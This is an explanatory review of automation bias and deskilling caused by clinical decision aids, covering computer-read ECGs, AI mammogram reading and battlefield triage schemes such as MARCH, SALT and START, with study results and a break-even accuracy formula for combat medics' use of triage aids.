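# Automation bias and skill loss from clinical AI, and how combat medics can keep their triage skills

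## Battlefield triage, decision aids and two ways an aid can weaken a medic's judgment

Clinicians increasingly use decision aids, software that gives them a diagnosis, a risk score, a marked finding or a priority but leaves the decision to them. Some aids read electrocardiograms, others mark possible cancers on mammograms or live colonoscopy video, and military researchers are building aids to help combat medics sort the wounded. A good aid improves decisions on average, but it can also weaken its user's judgment. Users may show automation bias, following the aid when it is wrong. They may also suffer deskilling, getting worse at the task over time and doing badly when the aid is unavailable. Most evidence on both problems comes from physicians in hospitals. Few studies cover combat medics, so conclusions about them rest largely on findings from other professions.

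### Sorting the wounded by hand

A combat medic is usually the first person with real medical training to reach a wounded soldier. With one casualty, US medics work through the threats to life in a fixed order, memorized as MARCH: massive hemorrhage, airway, respiration, circulation, and then head injury and hypothermia. The checks need almost no equipment. The medic looks and feels for heavy bleeding and stops it with a tourniquet, watches and listens to the breathing, feels for a pulse at the wrist, and checks whether the casualty can answer and follow a simple order.

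In a mass-casualty event, the wounded need more care than the available people and supplies can provide, so the medic must triage, sorting casualties by how urgently each needs treatment or evacuation. The long-standing scheme has four categories for the living. Immediate casualties will die soon without an intervention that could save them. Delayed casualties have serious wounds that can wait. Minimal casualties can mostly look after themselves. Expectant casualties have wounds so severe that the available care will not save them, so the medic keeps them comfortable and reassesses them if more help arrives.

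US military wording has moved away from this. A committee known as CoTCCC maintains Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), the US military's standard guidelines and training for treating casualties near the point of injury. Under its *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, the medic makes two passes. On the first, the medic only separates urgent casualties, who are dying now and need a lifesaving procedure, from everyone else. On the second, slower pass, the medic sorts casualties into urgent, priority and routine, the words evacuation planners already use. The formal definitions place expectant casualties under routine, though the explanatory text lists them as a separate category. The US Army Rangers' *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* also counts four categories. Its quick test for routine is whether the casualty can walk and talk. Routine casualties dress their own wounds where they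 can and may help with others.

Neither document gives a detailed sequence of measurements. Several older methods do, and SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) is a good example because its tags are close to the traditional categories. According to *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, the medic first calls out to everyone at once, telling those who can walk to go to a certain spot, and then tells the rest to wave. The medic then attends to people individually, starting with those who neither walk nor wave or who have an obvious threat to life, followed by the wavers and then the walkers.

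The medic then goes from person to person and gives only treatment that takes seconds: stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, releasing trapped air from the chest with a needle, or giving an antidote from an auto-injector. After that, a casualty who does not breathe even with an open airway is tagged dead. One who follows commands, has a pulse at the wrist, breathes without distress and is no longer bleeding heavily is tagged minimal or delayed, depending on how bad the wounds are. Any other casualty is tagged immediate if likely to survive with the resources available, and expectant if not.

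START (simple triage and rapid treatment) is cruder. The Chinese military's *Expert consensus on the evaluation and diagnosis of combat injuries* gives its rule of thumb as "30–2-can-do" and reports that US, British and Australian forces have used START in battle. The medic checks whether the casualty takes more than 30 breaths a minute, whether color takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingertip, and whether he can follow directions and walk. Each check yields a count or a yes-or-no answer, and a machine with the right sensors could supply most of them. Vital signs alone can't answer SALT's last question, because the answer can depend on evacuation. A man who is bleeding inside his abdomen may be immediate when a helicopter is ten minutes away and expectant when none is coming.

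Triage can go wrong in two directions. Undertriage means giving a casualty too low a priority. A typical case is a man who is bleeding inside the chest or belly, where a tourniquet can't be used, but is still talking and has a decent pulse. He gets a delayed tag and waits for the second helicopter. CoTCCC notes that survival drops significantly when blood or surgery takes longer than an hour, so the delay can kill him. Overtriage means giving a casualty too high a priority. This is mostly safe in a city hospital with spare beds, but in the field it uses blood, a litter team and a helicopter seat on a man who could have waited, so they are unavailable for a casualty who needs them immediately.

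Manual triage methods often make both errors. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* compared SALT with Sort, a score that combines blood pressure, breathing rate and level of consciousness, in adult trauma patients. SALT made 94.9% of Sort's immediate patients immediate, but also 27.3% of the others. Sort made 10.2% of all patients immediate, so for every 1,000 patients, judged against Sort, SALT correctly made about 97 immediate, missed 5 and over-triaged 245. SALT identified only 1.3% of the patients Sort made delayed. Sort is a crude standard because it ignores visible wounds, and some of those 245 patients may have needed immediate care. Still, manual triage is not reliable enough to be a gold standard, and this is the best argument for building an aid.

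### Going along with a wrong aid

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong, which researchers call a commission error, or to overlook what it fails to flag, an omission error.

A commission error means acting on wrong advice. In a made-up case, a tablet computes a priority from a finger sensor and displays "minimal" for a soldier with a small hole in his flank. He is young and fit, and his pulse and oxygen still look normal. The medic has noticed that he is pale and sweating and is about to call him "immediate", but then sees the screen and sends him to sit with the walking wounded.

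An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the same tablet monitors twelve casualties and sounds an alarm when one gets worse. A burned man's throat is slowly swelling shut, but his readings stay normal until very late, so no alarm sounds. Without the tablet, the medic would have walked down the line every few minutes and heard the change in the man's voice. Omission errors are probably harder to catch than commission errors because the medic has no recommendation to question.

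A mistake made with an aid counts as automation bias only if the aid contributed to it. If the medic would have missed the bleed in the flank anyway, the aid did not cause the mistake. A proper test therefore needs to measure how the same people, or people like them, handle the same cases without the aid.

The closest thing to such a test on soldiers did not involve medicine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less for each. For most of the aircraft, the cadets then received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared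 with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The trials counted include those in which the AI's advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors including practice scores and familiarity with AI.

That is mildly good news about soldiers. Kahn and colleagues think that training explains the gap, though they admit that their design cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public), and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were future officers looking at pictures, with no real casualties present. The experiment did not test omission errors. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is always highly accurate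 than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for triage, better software will assign fewer wrong priorities, but each remaining one will be more dangerous.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and letting it fade

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a machine takes over part of the task. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from "upskilling inhibition", in which a person never acquires the skill because the machine was there from the start of training. One paper they review describes a concern that if software handles all the simple slides, the next generation of pathologists may never become fluent with ordinary cases. A medic who has sorted casualties only with a tablet would be in the same position.

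Skill decay is the decline of a trained skill through lack of practice. Natali and colleagues list it as another name for deskilling, but for medics the two should be distinguished. A medic who goes a year without a mass casualty event will lose some skill with or without triage software, and taking the software away would not prevent that.

Automation bias causes errors while a medic is using an aid, whereas deskilling appears once the aid is switched off. In a hypothetical example, a medic working alone sorts 80 of 100 casualties correctly. An aid sorts 90 correctly, and the medic follows it every time, so the medic's score rises to 90. Without the aid, the medic would have correctly sorted seven of the ten casualties it got wrong. Automation bias caused those seven errors, even though the total score improved. If the aid is removed the next morning, the medic may well score 80 again, which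 would show no deskilling.

If the aid is right every time for a year, a study of that year would find no automation bias, because there is no wrong advice to follow. But a medic who stopped feeling for pulses might still score only 70 when working alone at the end of the year. That drop would not prove deskilling, because ordinary skill decay could also have lowered the score by ten points. Researchers would need a second group of medics who spent the same year without the aid. Studying failure to learn requires a different design, since beginners have no earlier score to compare against. Researchers would compare trainees who learned with the aid to trainees who learned without it, testing both groups unaided.

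Writers on the subject do confuse over-reliance with deskilling. Natali and colleagues describe a warning about deskilling by Kapoor and colleagues (2019) that uses as its example an experiment in which hospital residents read electrocardiograms less accurately when the computer's annotation was wrong. That is a commission error made with the computer on, and the experiment has no bearing on how well the residents read without it. The two problems may well worsen each other, since a medic who stops checking gets less practice, and a medic with less practice is less able to notice a bad recommendation. But some papers in the review treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a result.

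Medics have reason to worry about both. An aid learns from records of past patients, and few of them may resemble a blast casualty in the cold with a tourniquet on each leg. Sánchez recounts a case in which a medical program did badly on new patients for a long time before anyone noticed. Hundreds of US hospitals ran a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy. A medic using a program such as APPRAISE, which estimates the risk that a casualty is bleeding severely, would be no better able to judge its accuracy.

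The aid may also be unavailable. Batteries run down, sensors get lost or soaked in blood, and jamming disables any aid that depends on a network. Hospital staff can usually wait for the system to come back or call in a colleague, but a medic with six casualties in a ditch can do neither and must rely on unaided skill.

### How much direct evidence of deskilling exists

Both recent reviews found very little evidence on deskilling from medical AI. Natali and colleagues searched three databases, followed up citations and found 22 papers that deal seriously with the subject. Six report interviews about what clinicians and other professionals expect or fear, fourteen are reviews or essays, and two are opinion pieces. None tests how well clinicians work unaided before and after using AI. Natali and colleagues draw 17 concerns from these papers, ranging from weaker physical examination to poorer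 moral judgment, but the concerns show little more than that people are worried. They also write of "a lack of systematic evidence" on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs.

A year later Sánchez found one direct test, a Polish study of doctors' unaided colonoscopies after AI came into routine use. Their detection of precancerous growths fell. Sánchez grades the result as a "signal", his label for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. He worked alone and chose studies by judgment, so he could have missed others. He also notes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm, so evidence for deskilling is scarce partly because few studies have tried to find it.

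Neither review covers medics. Sánchez included only studies of physicians and physicians in training, and the papers in the systematic part of the other review range from radiology to fertility medicine, but none covers battlefield care. It is not obvious whether an aid would erode medics' skills more or less than those of the clinicians studied. An endoscopist looks for growths every working week, so an aid that takes over the looking removes much of that practice. A medic may go through a whole deployment without a mass-casualty event, so the software would displace less daily practice. The medic's skill would also start from a lower base, which could make ordinary skill decay a bigger problem for medics than deskilling.

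## Computer-read electrocardiograms

For decades, clinicians have used a decision aid that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Automation bias is easy to measure with this aid because researchers can print a wrong diagnosis on an ECG and see who accepts it.

### The diagnosis at the top of the page

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to record the heart from twelve angles, called leads. Software in the machine measures the tracing, checks the measurements against stored criteria and almost at once prints a few words on the page, such as "normal sinus rhythm" for an ordinary heartbeat or "acute myocardial infarction" for a heart attack. A cardiologist may not see the page until hours later, so the first reader is often a paramedic or junior doctor who may have to act before an expert can help. The most urgent finding is ST-elevation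 myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that raises one segment of the tracing and usually means a coronary artery is blocked. An ambulance crew that spots one can drive straight to a hospital able to reopen the artery.

The software measures well but is much less reliable at diagnosis. In a teaching article for emergency doctors, McLaren (2022) says that it labels each abnormality separately, can't compare the tracing with the patient's older ones and takes no account of the patient. He cites a study in which the computer correctly identified about 95% of normal rhythms but only 53.5% of other rhythms. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes another study, of 200 prehospital ECGs. The software detected 58 of 100 STEMIs and gave no false alarms on the other 100 tracings. When it missed a STEMI, the most common printouts were "data quality prohibits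 interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". A crew using that software had good reason to trust a STEMI warning, but not to rule out a STEMI when no warning appeared.

McLaren describes a possible omission error of this kind. A healthy 50-year-old had chest pain on exertion, and the computer labelled the ECG normal. The doctors also missed the signs and kept the patient under observation. The next day an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, showed a 99% blockage. The patient had waited 22 hours for treatment. Nobody can tell from one case whether the doctors would have seen the signs without the label.

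### From 23 tracings to 9,000 readings

To answer that, researchers need the same tracings read with and without the computer's diagnosis. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) collected 9,000 such readings from 30 young doctors in Brno, Czech Republic. They built on two smaller experiments with hospital doctors in specialist training. The earlier was *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003). Novotny and colleagues report that its 30 participants read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis, and that the computer's wrong diagnoses significantly influenced their answers.

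Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave just over 100 residents the same ECG with a short description of the patient. Some copies included a wrong computer reading. It changed what residents recommended but not how they interpreted the tracing. Of those who saw the wrong reading, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who had independently read the ECG as showing too little blood flow to the heart, the figures were 54% and 25%. The computer reading seems to have made residents more willing to act on a conclusion they had already reached. Studies that mark only the diagnosis, as the Brno group's did, will miss this effect.

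The Brno researchers chose 100 ECGs from real patients, and three cardiologists agreed on the right diagnosis for each. Eleven ECGs were normal and 23 showed life-threatening conditions. The researchers removed the machine's text and gave paper copies to 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows in fields such as hematology and gastroenterology. The fellows were on average in their third year of postgraduate training, and all worked regular shifts in the hospital's general emergency department.

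Every fellow read all 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round the tracing carried no diagnosis and the fellows wrote their own. In another it carried one diagnosis, deliberately wrong on half the tracings, and the fellows either confirmed it or wrote something else. Half the fellows did these two rounds in the opposite order. In the last round each tracing came with four diagnoses, exactly one of them right, and the fellows had to pick. Nobody had a time limit, a patient history or any feedback until the study ended. Two cardiologists marked each answer as correct, almost correct (the essential diagnosis with small details missing), incorrect or dangerously incorrect. This is how often the fellows were fully correct:

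| What came with the tracing | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| One diagnosis, correct | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| One diagnosis, wrong | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| Four diagnoses, one correct | about 70% (both groups together) | about 70% (both groups together) |

The figures for a single diagnosis come from *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk on the same 9,000 readings. The unaided figures come from *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation by junior medical fellows* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2015), a study by the same group with 100 ECGs and 29 fellows.

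The last row is an estimate. Novotny and colleagues give odds ratios, which evidently compare each condition with wrong advice. After wrong advice, the two groups together were right about 34.5% of the time, or odds of 0.53 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.43, the odds ratio for four diagnoses, gives 2.3 to 1, or about 70%. The estimate is probably close, because the same calculation for no advice, with an odds ratio of 1.40, gives 42%, the average of the two unaided figures.

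Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, write that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" for cardiology fellows and the other group, respectively, when the automated diagnosis was wrong. These figures are the percentage-point differences between accuracy with correct advice and accuracy with wrong advice. Compared with no advice, a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by about 7 points for the cardiology fellows and about 8 for the others, while a correct one raised it by 36 and 50 points.

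Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the computer's wrong diagnoses and the other fellows 42.3%, though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups would have misread many of those tracings without any advice, so the net loss of 7 or 8 correct readings in every 100 is a better measure of automation bias. Correct advice also hid the difference in skill between the groups, which did equally well when they had it. The cardiology fellows did better only when the computer's diagnosis was wrong or missing.

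The fellows also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. On tracings they read correctly, cardiology fellows averaged 7.95 without advice and 8.17 with one diagnosis, and the other fellows averaged 6.96 and 7.36. Fellows who answered correctly were less confident when the printed diagnosis was wrong. Cardiology fellows averaged 8.40 when it was right and 7.76 when it was wrong, and the other fellows averaged 7.47 and 7.05.

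Confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy in every round. Its correlation with scores was 0.21 in both groups without advice, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the rest. Bond and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether an answer was correct from a fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. It was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. These results give little support to a rule that lets medics override an aid when they feel sure.

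### Why four diagnoses did better than one

Averaged over right and wrong advice, fellows were correct about 60% of the time when shown a single diagnosis and about 70% when shown a list of four. Novotny and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A fellow shown one diagnosis looks for signs that fit it, while a fellow shown four has to look for signs that distinguish them, which is slower and more deliberate. Confidence was slightly lower with four diagnoses and matched accuracy a little better, as one would expect if the fellows were thinking harder.

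The design allows more ordinary explanations. The correct answer was always on the list, which made the task a multiple-choice test where guessing alone would have scored 25%, whereas the single diagnosis was right only half the time. The list also always came last, when the fellows were seeing each tracing for the third time. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that some self-training is possible, though they point to the four-week gaps and the lack of feedback.

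Readers given a list also scored about 15 points lower than readers given one correct diagnosis. If the figures for both groups hold, readers do better with a single diagnosis when it is right more than about 69% of the time. Below that, they do better with a list, provided it contains the right diagnosis. If a machine's single diagnosis were right 61% of the time, its readers would score about 66%. To match that, a list from which readers must pick one of four diagnoses would have to include the right one about 94% of the time, because readers would miss every tracing whose list omitted it. Letting readers write in a fifth answer would lower this requirement, but the Brno group did not test that.

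The idea may transfer badly to triage anyway, because a medic has only a few categories to choose from and a list of four would include nearly all of them. An aid could show the two most likely categories with the signs that separate them, but this experiment provides little evidence on whether that would work.

### How often an aid has to be right

An aid that is sometimes wrong can still leave its users better off. Call the users' unaided accuracy A0, their accuracy after correct advice A+, and their accuracy after wrong advice A−. If the aid is right a fraction p of the time, its users' average accuracy is

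p × A+ + (1 − p) × A−

The aid helps only if this is greater than A0. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p > (A0 − A−) / (A+ − A−)

The share of advice that must be correct for the aid to break even is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from correct advice. For cardiology fellows this is (48.9 − 41.7) / (84.9 − 41.7), or about 17%. For the other fellows it is (35.9 − 27.4) / (86.4 − 27.4), or about 14%. On these figures, an aid that was wrong four times out of five would still have helped.

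That break-even is suspiciously low, partly because of how answers were marked. Fellows who were shown a correct diagnosis could confirm it and hand in a complete answer, while fellows without one had to write their own and scored only "almost correct" if they left out a detail. In the 2015 paper, unaided accuracy rises to 70.1% for cardiology fellows and 55.0% for the others when almost-correct answers are counted too. Using those figures in the formula without changing A+ and A− raises the break-even to 66% and 47%, respectively. These are upper limits, because looser marking would also raise A+ and A−, which would lower the break-even.

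Real machines probably meet most of these thresholds. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found that about 39% of the automatic readings of 526 patients' ECGs were wrong. On the strict marks, a machine that is right 61% of the time would raise cardiology fellows' scores from 49% to about 68% and the others' from 36% to about 63%. The only threshold it misses is the 66% upper limit for cardiology fellows.

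The break-even also depends on how the reader uses the aid. Someone who copies the aid every time has an A+ of 100% and an A− of zero, so the break-even equals A0, and the aid has to be more accurate than its user to help. The medic in the earlier example, who sorts 80 casualties in 100 correctly by himself, would need an aid that is right more than 80% of the time if he followed it blindly. The fellows' break-even was low because they kept checking the aid and rejected between 58% and 69% of its wrong diagnoses.

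Average accuracy can also hide worse performance on the most dangerous cases. On the same 200 ambulance ECGs, a crew that copied the printout would be right on 158, or 79%, and would find 58 of the 100 STEMIs. Another crew, reading unaided, might find 70 STEMIs but raise 30 false alarms, and so be right on only 140. The copying crew would score higher but miss 12 more STEMIs, the heart attacks that most need fast treatment. The break-even is useful for choosing a triage aid only if it is calculated separately for the dangerous cases or weights errors by their seriousness.

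### Nurses, students and ambulance crews

The Brno readers were all doctors, but Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) tested a wider group in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*. Their 892 participants included 259 residents, 137 medical students, 82 nurses and 191 allied health professionals. Each read 30 ECGs with a short clinical statement, then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report attached. With the report, accuracy rose by 15.1% and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Accuracy rose most for medical students (19.9%) and least for cardiology fellows (10.9%), and it rose by 16.2% for nurses.

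This pattern matches the results from Brno, where the less expert group also gained more from correct advice. But people always read the tracings with the report second, so some of the gain, and probably a good part of the time saved, may come from having seen the tracings before. The overall gain also doesn't show how people did on tracings where the report was wrong. If the report made few errors, people could have followed every one and still improved on average.

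In *SPICED-ACS*, a 2019 online survey by Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 91 clinicians read 36 ECGs from an imagined man with chest pain and decided whether each showed a STEMI. Ambulance staff were the largest group. The researchers gave most of the ECGs an invented percentage for how certain the computer was of a STEMI. A high percentage roughly halved the odds of a correct answer compared with no percentage. Accuracy, estimated from the paper's counts and odds ratios, was about 79% with no percentage, 81% with a low one and 65% with a high one.

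Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low percentage makes readers look harder. However, only 12 of the 36 tracings were STEMIs, so a high percentage assigned at random would be misleading about twice as often as it was right, and readers who simply believed it would do badly. This can't fully explain the result either, because readers did hardly better with an accurate percentage than with an inaccurate one. The paper also concludes that showing a percentage improves accuracy overall, but by its own counts readers were correct 74% of the time with a percentage and 79% without one. For designers of these aids, the most important result is that a high percentage assigned at random made trained clinicians less accurate.

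Readers can also trust an aid too little. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) showed 23 hospital physicians nine ECGs, three of them with a written diagnosis, and told them it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. The diagnosis was always right. Accuracy rose from 56% without help to 80% with it, so the physicians still failed to give the correct answer a fifth of the time. Highlighting the relevant parts of the tracing instead gave 66%, a gain that could be chance in so small a group. Some physicians mentioned that they had read the ECG themselves before looking at the suggestion. McLaren relays an expert's advice that non-experts do the same by covering the printout, and some researchers have built this order into the display.

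### Rarer errors and real patients

The computer's diagnosis was wrong on half of the tracings the Brno fellows read, compared with 39% in the 526-patient study and a far smaller share in some narrower tasks. People who often see an aid make mistakes grow wary of it, so the fellows may have been harder to mislead than doctors using an ordinary machine. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite also suggests this. Sánchez similarly warns against assuming that error rates from a mammography experiment with simulated advice would hold in practice. With a more accurate machine, the fellows' A− would probably have been lower and the break-even higher.

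*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined Swedish primary care records for 988 patients whose ECG software had reported one of those two irregular heart rhythms. The software was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Doctors left 36 of those errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients went on to receive blood thinners they did not need. The less expert Brno fellows accepted wrong diagnoses at close to the same rate, although wrong diagnoses were much rarer in the Swedish records. The records can't show whether the doctors would have misread some of those tracings without the software.

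*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) covers a much larger set of records, 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. Physicians altered about 30% of the automatic reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience altered 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years altered 41.5%. But those with more than 36 years altered only 28.4%, so experience alone does not explain the differences. Some unchanged reports may have been right, and the researchers did not check which ones were, so the figures are consistent with automation bias among junior doctors but do not prove it.

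No patients were present in the Brno experiment, which could have distorted the results in either direction. A fellow with unlimited time can work through a tracing lead by lead, while a doctor with a full waiting room has more reason to accept the computer's reading. But a doctor who can see the patient may also have more reason to doubt it, for example when the reading is "normal" and the patient is grey and clutching his chest. A medic sorting casualties would be under time pressure and able to see the wounded, and none of these experiments combined those two conditions.

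## AI-assisted mammogram reading

The electrocardiogram experiments mostly tested commission errors, because the misleading advice was a printed diagnosis that readers could accept or reject. Software that reads mammograms, X-rays of the breast, can also lead to omission errors. It marks only the spots it scores as suspicious, so a cancer it misses is left unmarked, like healthy tissue.

### The BI-RADS scale

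Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). A 0 means the radiologist needs more images. A 1 means there is nothing to report and a 2 means there is a benign finding, and after either grade the woman goes back to routine screening. A 3 means the finding is probably benign, with a chance of cancer no higher than 2%, and usually leads to another scan in about six months. Grades 4 (suspicious) and 5 (very likely cancer) normally lead to a biopsy, and grade 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

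The grade determines what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis. In an example from *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, a score of 3 or more meant calling the woman back for more tests. A radiologist who lowered a 3 to a 2 because the software suggested it would send her home without those tests.

### Wrong grades from a supposed AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. The suggested grade was correct on all of the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. On the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group. This is how often they chose the correct grade:

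| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the top row may not all be automation bias, because nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore measured A+ and A− in the break-even formula, but not A0. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half the mammograms correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and correct ones raised it by 30. If they would have graded 70% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points and correct ones raised it by only 10. The 12 mammograms with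 wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others, which would explain part of the gap.

The radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the software. On the last 40 mammograms, accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. If each group's accuracy was the same throughout, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% on those 40, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. The two less experienced groups would then have done better by accepting every suggestion. They could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, and telling them to trust the software less would not have fixed that.

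Bad advice can also change a patient's care without changing the grade. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with radiology residents. When the AI estimate was wrong but residents still gave the right BI-RADS grade, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right plan, made up only 4.3% of evaluations. Southern and Arnsten found the same split between reading and plan among residents reading electrocardiograms. A test of a triage aid should therefore record which casualties the medic treats and evacuates first, as well as the category on the tag.

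### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026.

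Forty of the 60 women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 14 whose cancer the software had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% (about ten cancers) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it. Because the same people had already read the same images unaided, there is good reason to attribute the drop to the software. Dratsch's experiment could not support that conclusion.

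The eye tracking gives some idea of how such an omission error forms. The reader has learned that the software usually marks anything suspicious. When it doesn't mark a tumor (it may mark another spot, since Taib's team describes the software as failing to highlight "the correct area"), the reader searches a little less, and their eyes pause 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. They only glance at a faint shadow they would otherwise have looked at twice, or don't look at it at all, and pass the mammogram as normal.

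The change in how often readers' eyes paused is small, though. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over images without marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In that time, the two rates give about 12 and 11 pauses. One lost pause seems unlikely to account for a drop of 32 points. Many readers probably looked straight at the tumor and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. Testing that would require counting how often their eyes landed on the cancers they missed.

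Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call any woman back. The set also contained 14 healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked. Readers correctly cleared 21% of them when working alone and 39% with the software, despite its false marks. A general drop in recalls would explain both this improvement and the missed cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, which also used a set with far more cancers than normal, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 28% and cut reading time by 38%.

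The software could still have caused the shift. It marked three spots on one healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram unaided, but only two did with the software, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib's team stresses that readers' eye movements changed only where the software was wrong. That is odd, because readers can't know when an unmarked area hides a cancer, so they should also search less on images the software correctly left unmarked. The study had only six such images, so it may have been too small to detect that change.

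In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Searching less is not harmful in itself, and this way of searching helps as long as the software has marked the area containing the cancer.

### Does experience protect?

Experience gave partial protection in Dratsch's experiment. Accuracy was 60 percentage points lower after wrong suggestions than after correct ones for inexperienced radiologists, 57 points lower for the moderately experienced and 37 points lower for the very experienced. When the suggested grade was too high, the average bias scores for these groups were 4.0, 2.4 and 1.2. Inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI a median of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and their own grading a 2, so deferring must have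 seemed sensible to them. Still, the very experienced group, which had only five people, misgraded more than half the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he had expected the less experienced to be swayed but was surprised that the experts were too.

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, led an experiment that found a smaller difference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and then with AI grades, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one step. When the radiologists saw the grade before they had decided, they followed it in 36.1% of the shifted cases. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so these rates represent 25 and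 18 cases out of 60, and one person could easily account for the difference.

In a third round, the display added heatmaps, colored overlays showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI's grade. The overall rate fell to 17.8%, and the least experienced readers improved most. The heatmaps always came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

A study of brain scans gave a clearer result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and some scans had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when the marks were hidden and 23.3% when they were shown. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% in both cases.

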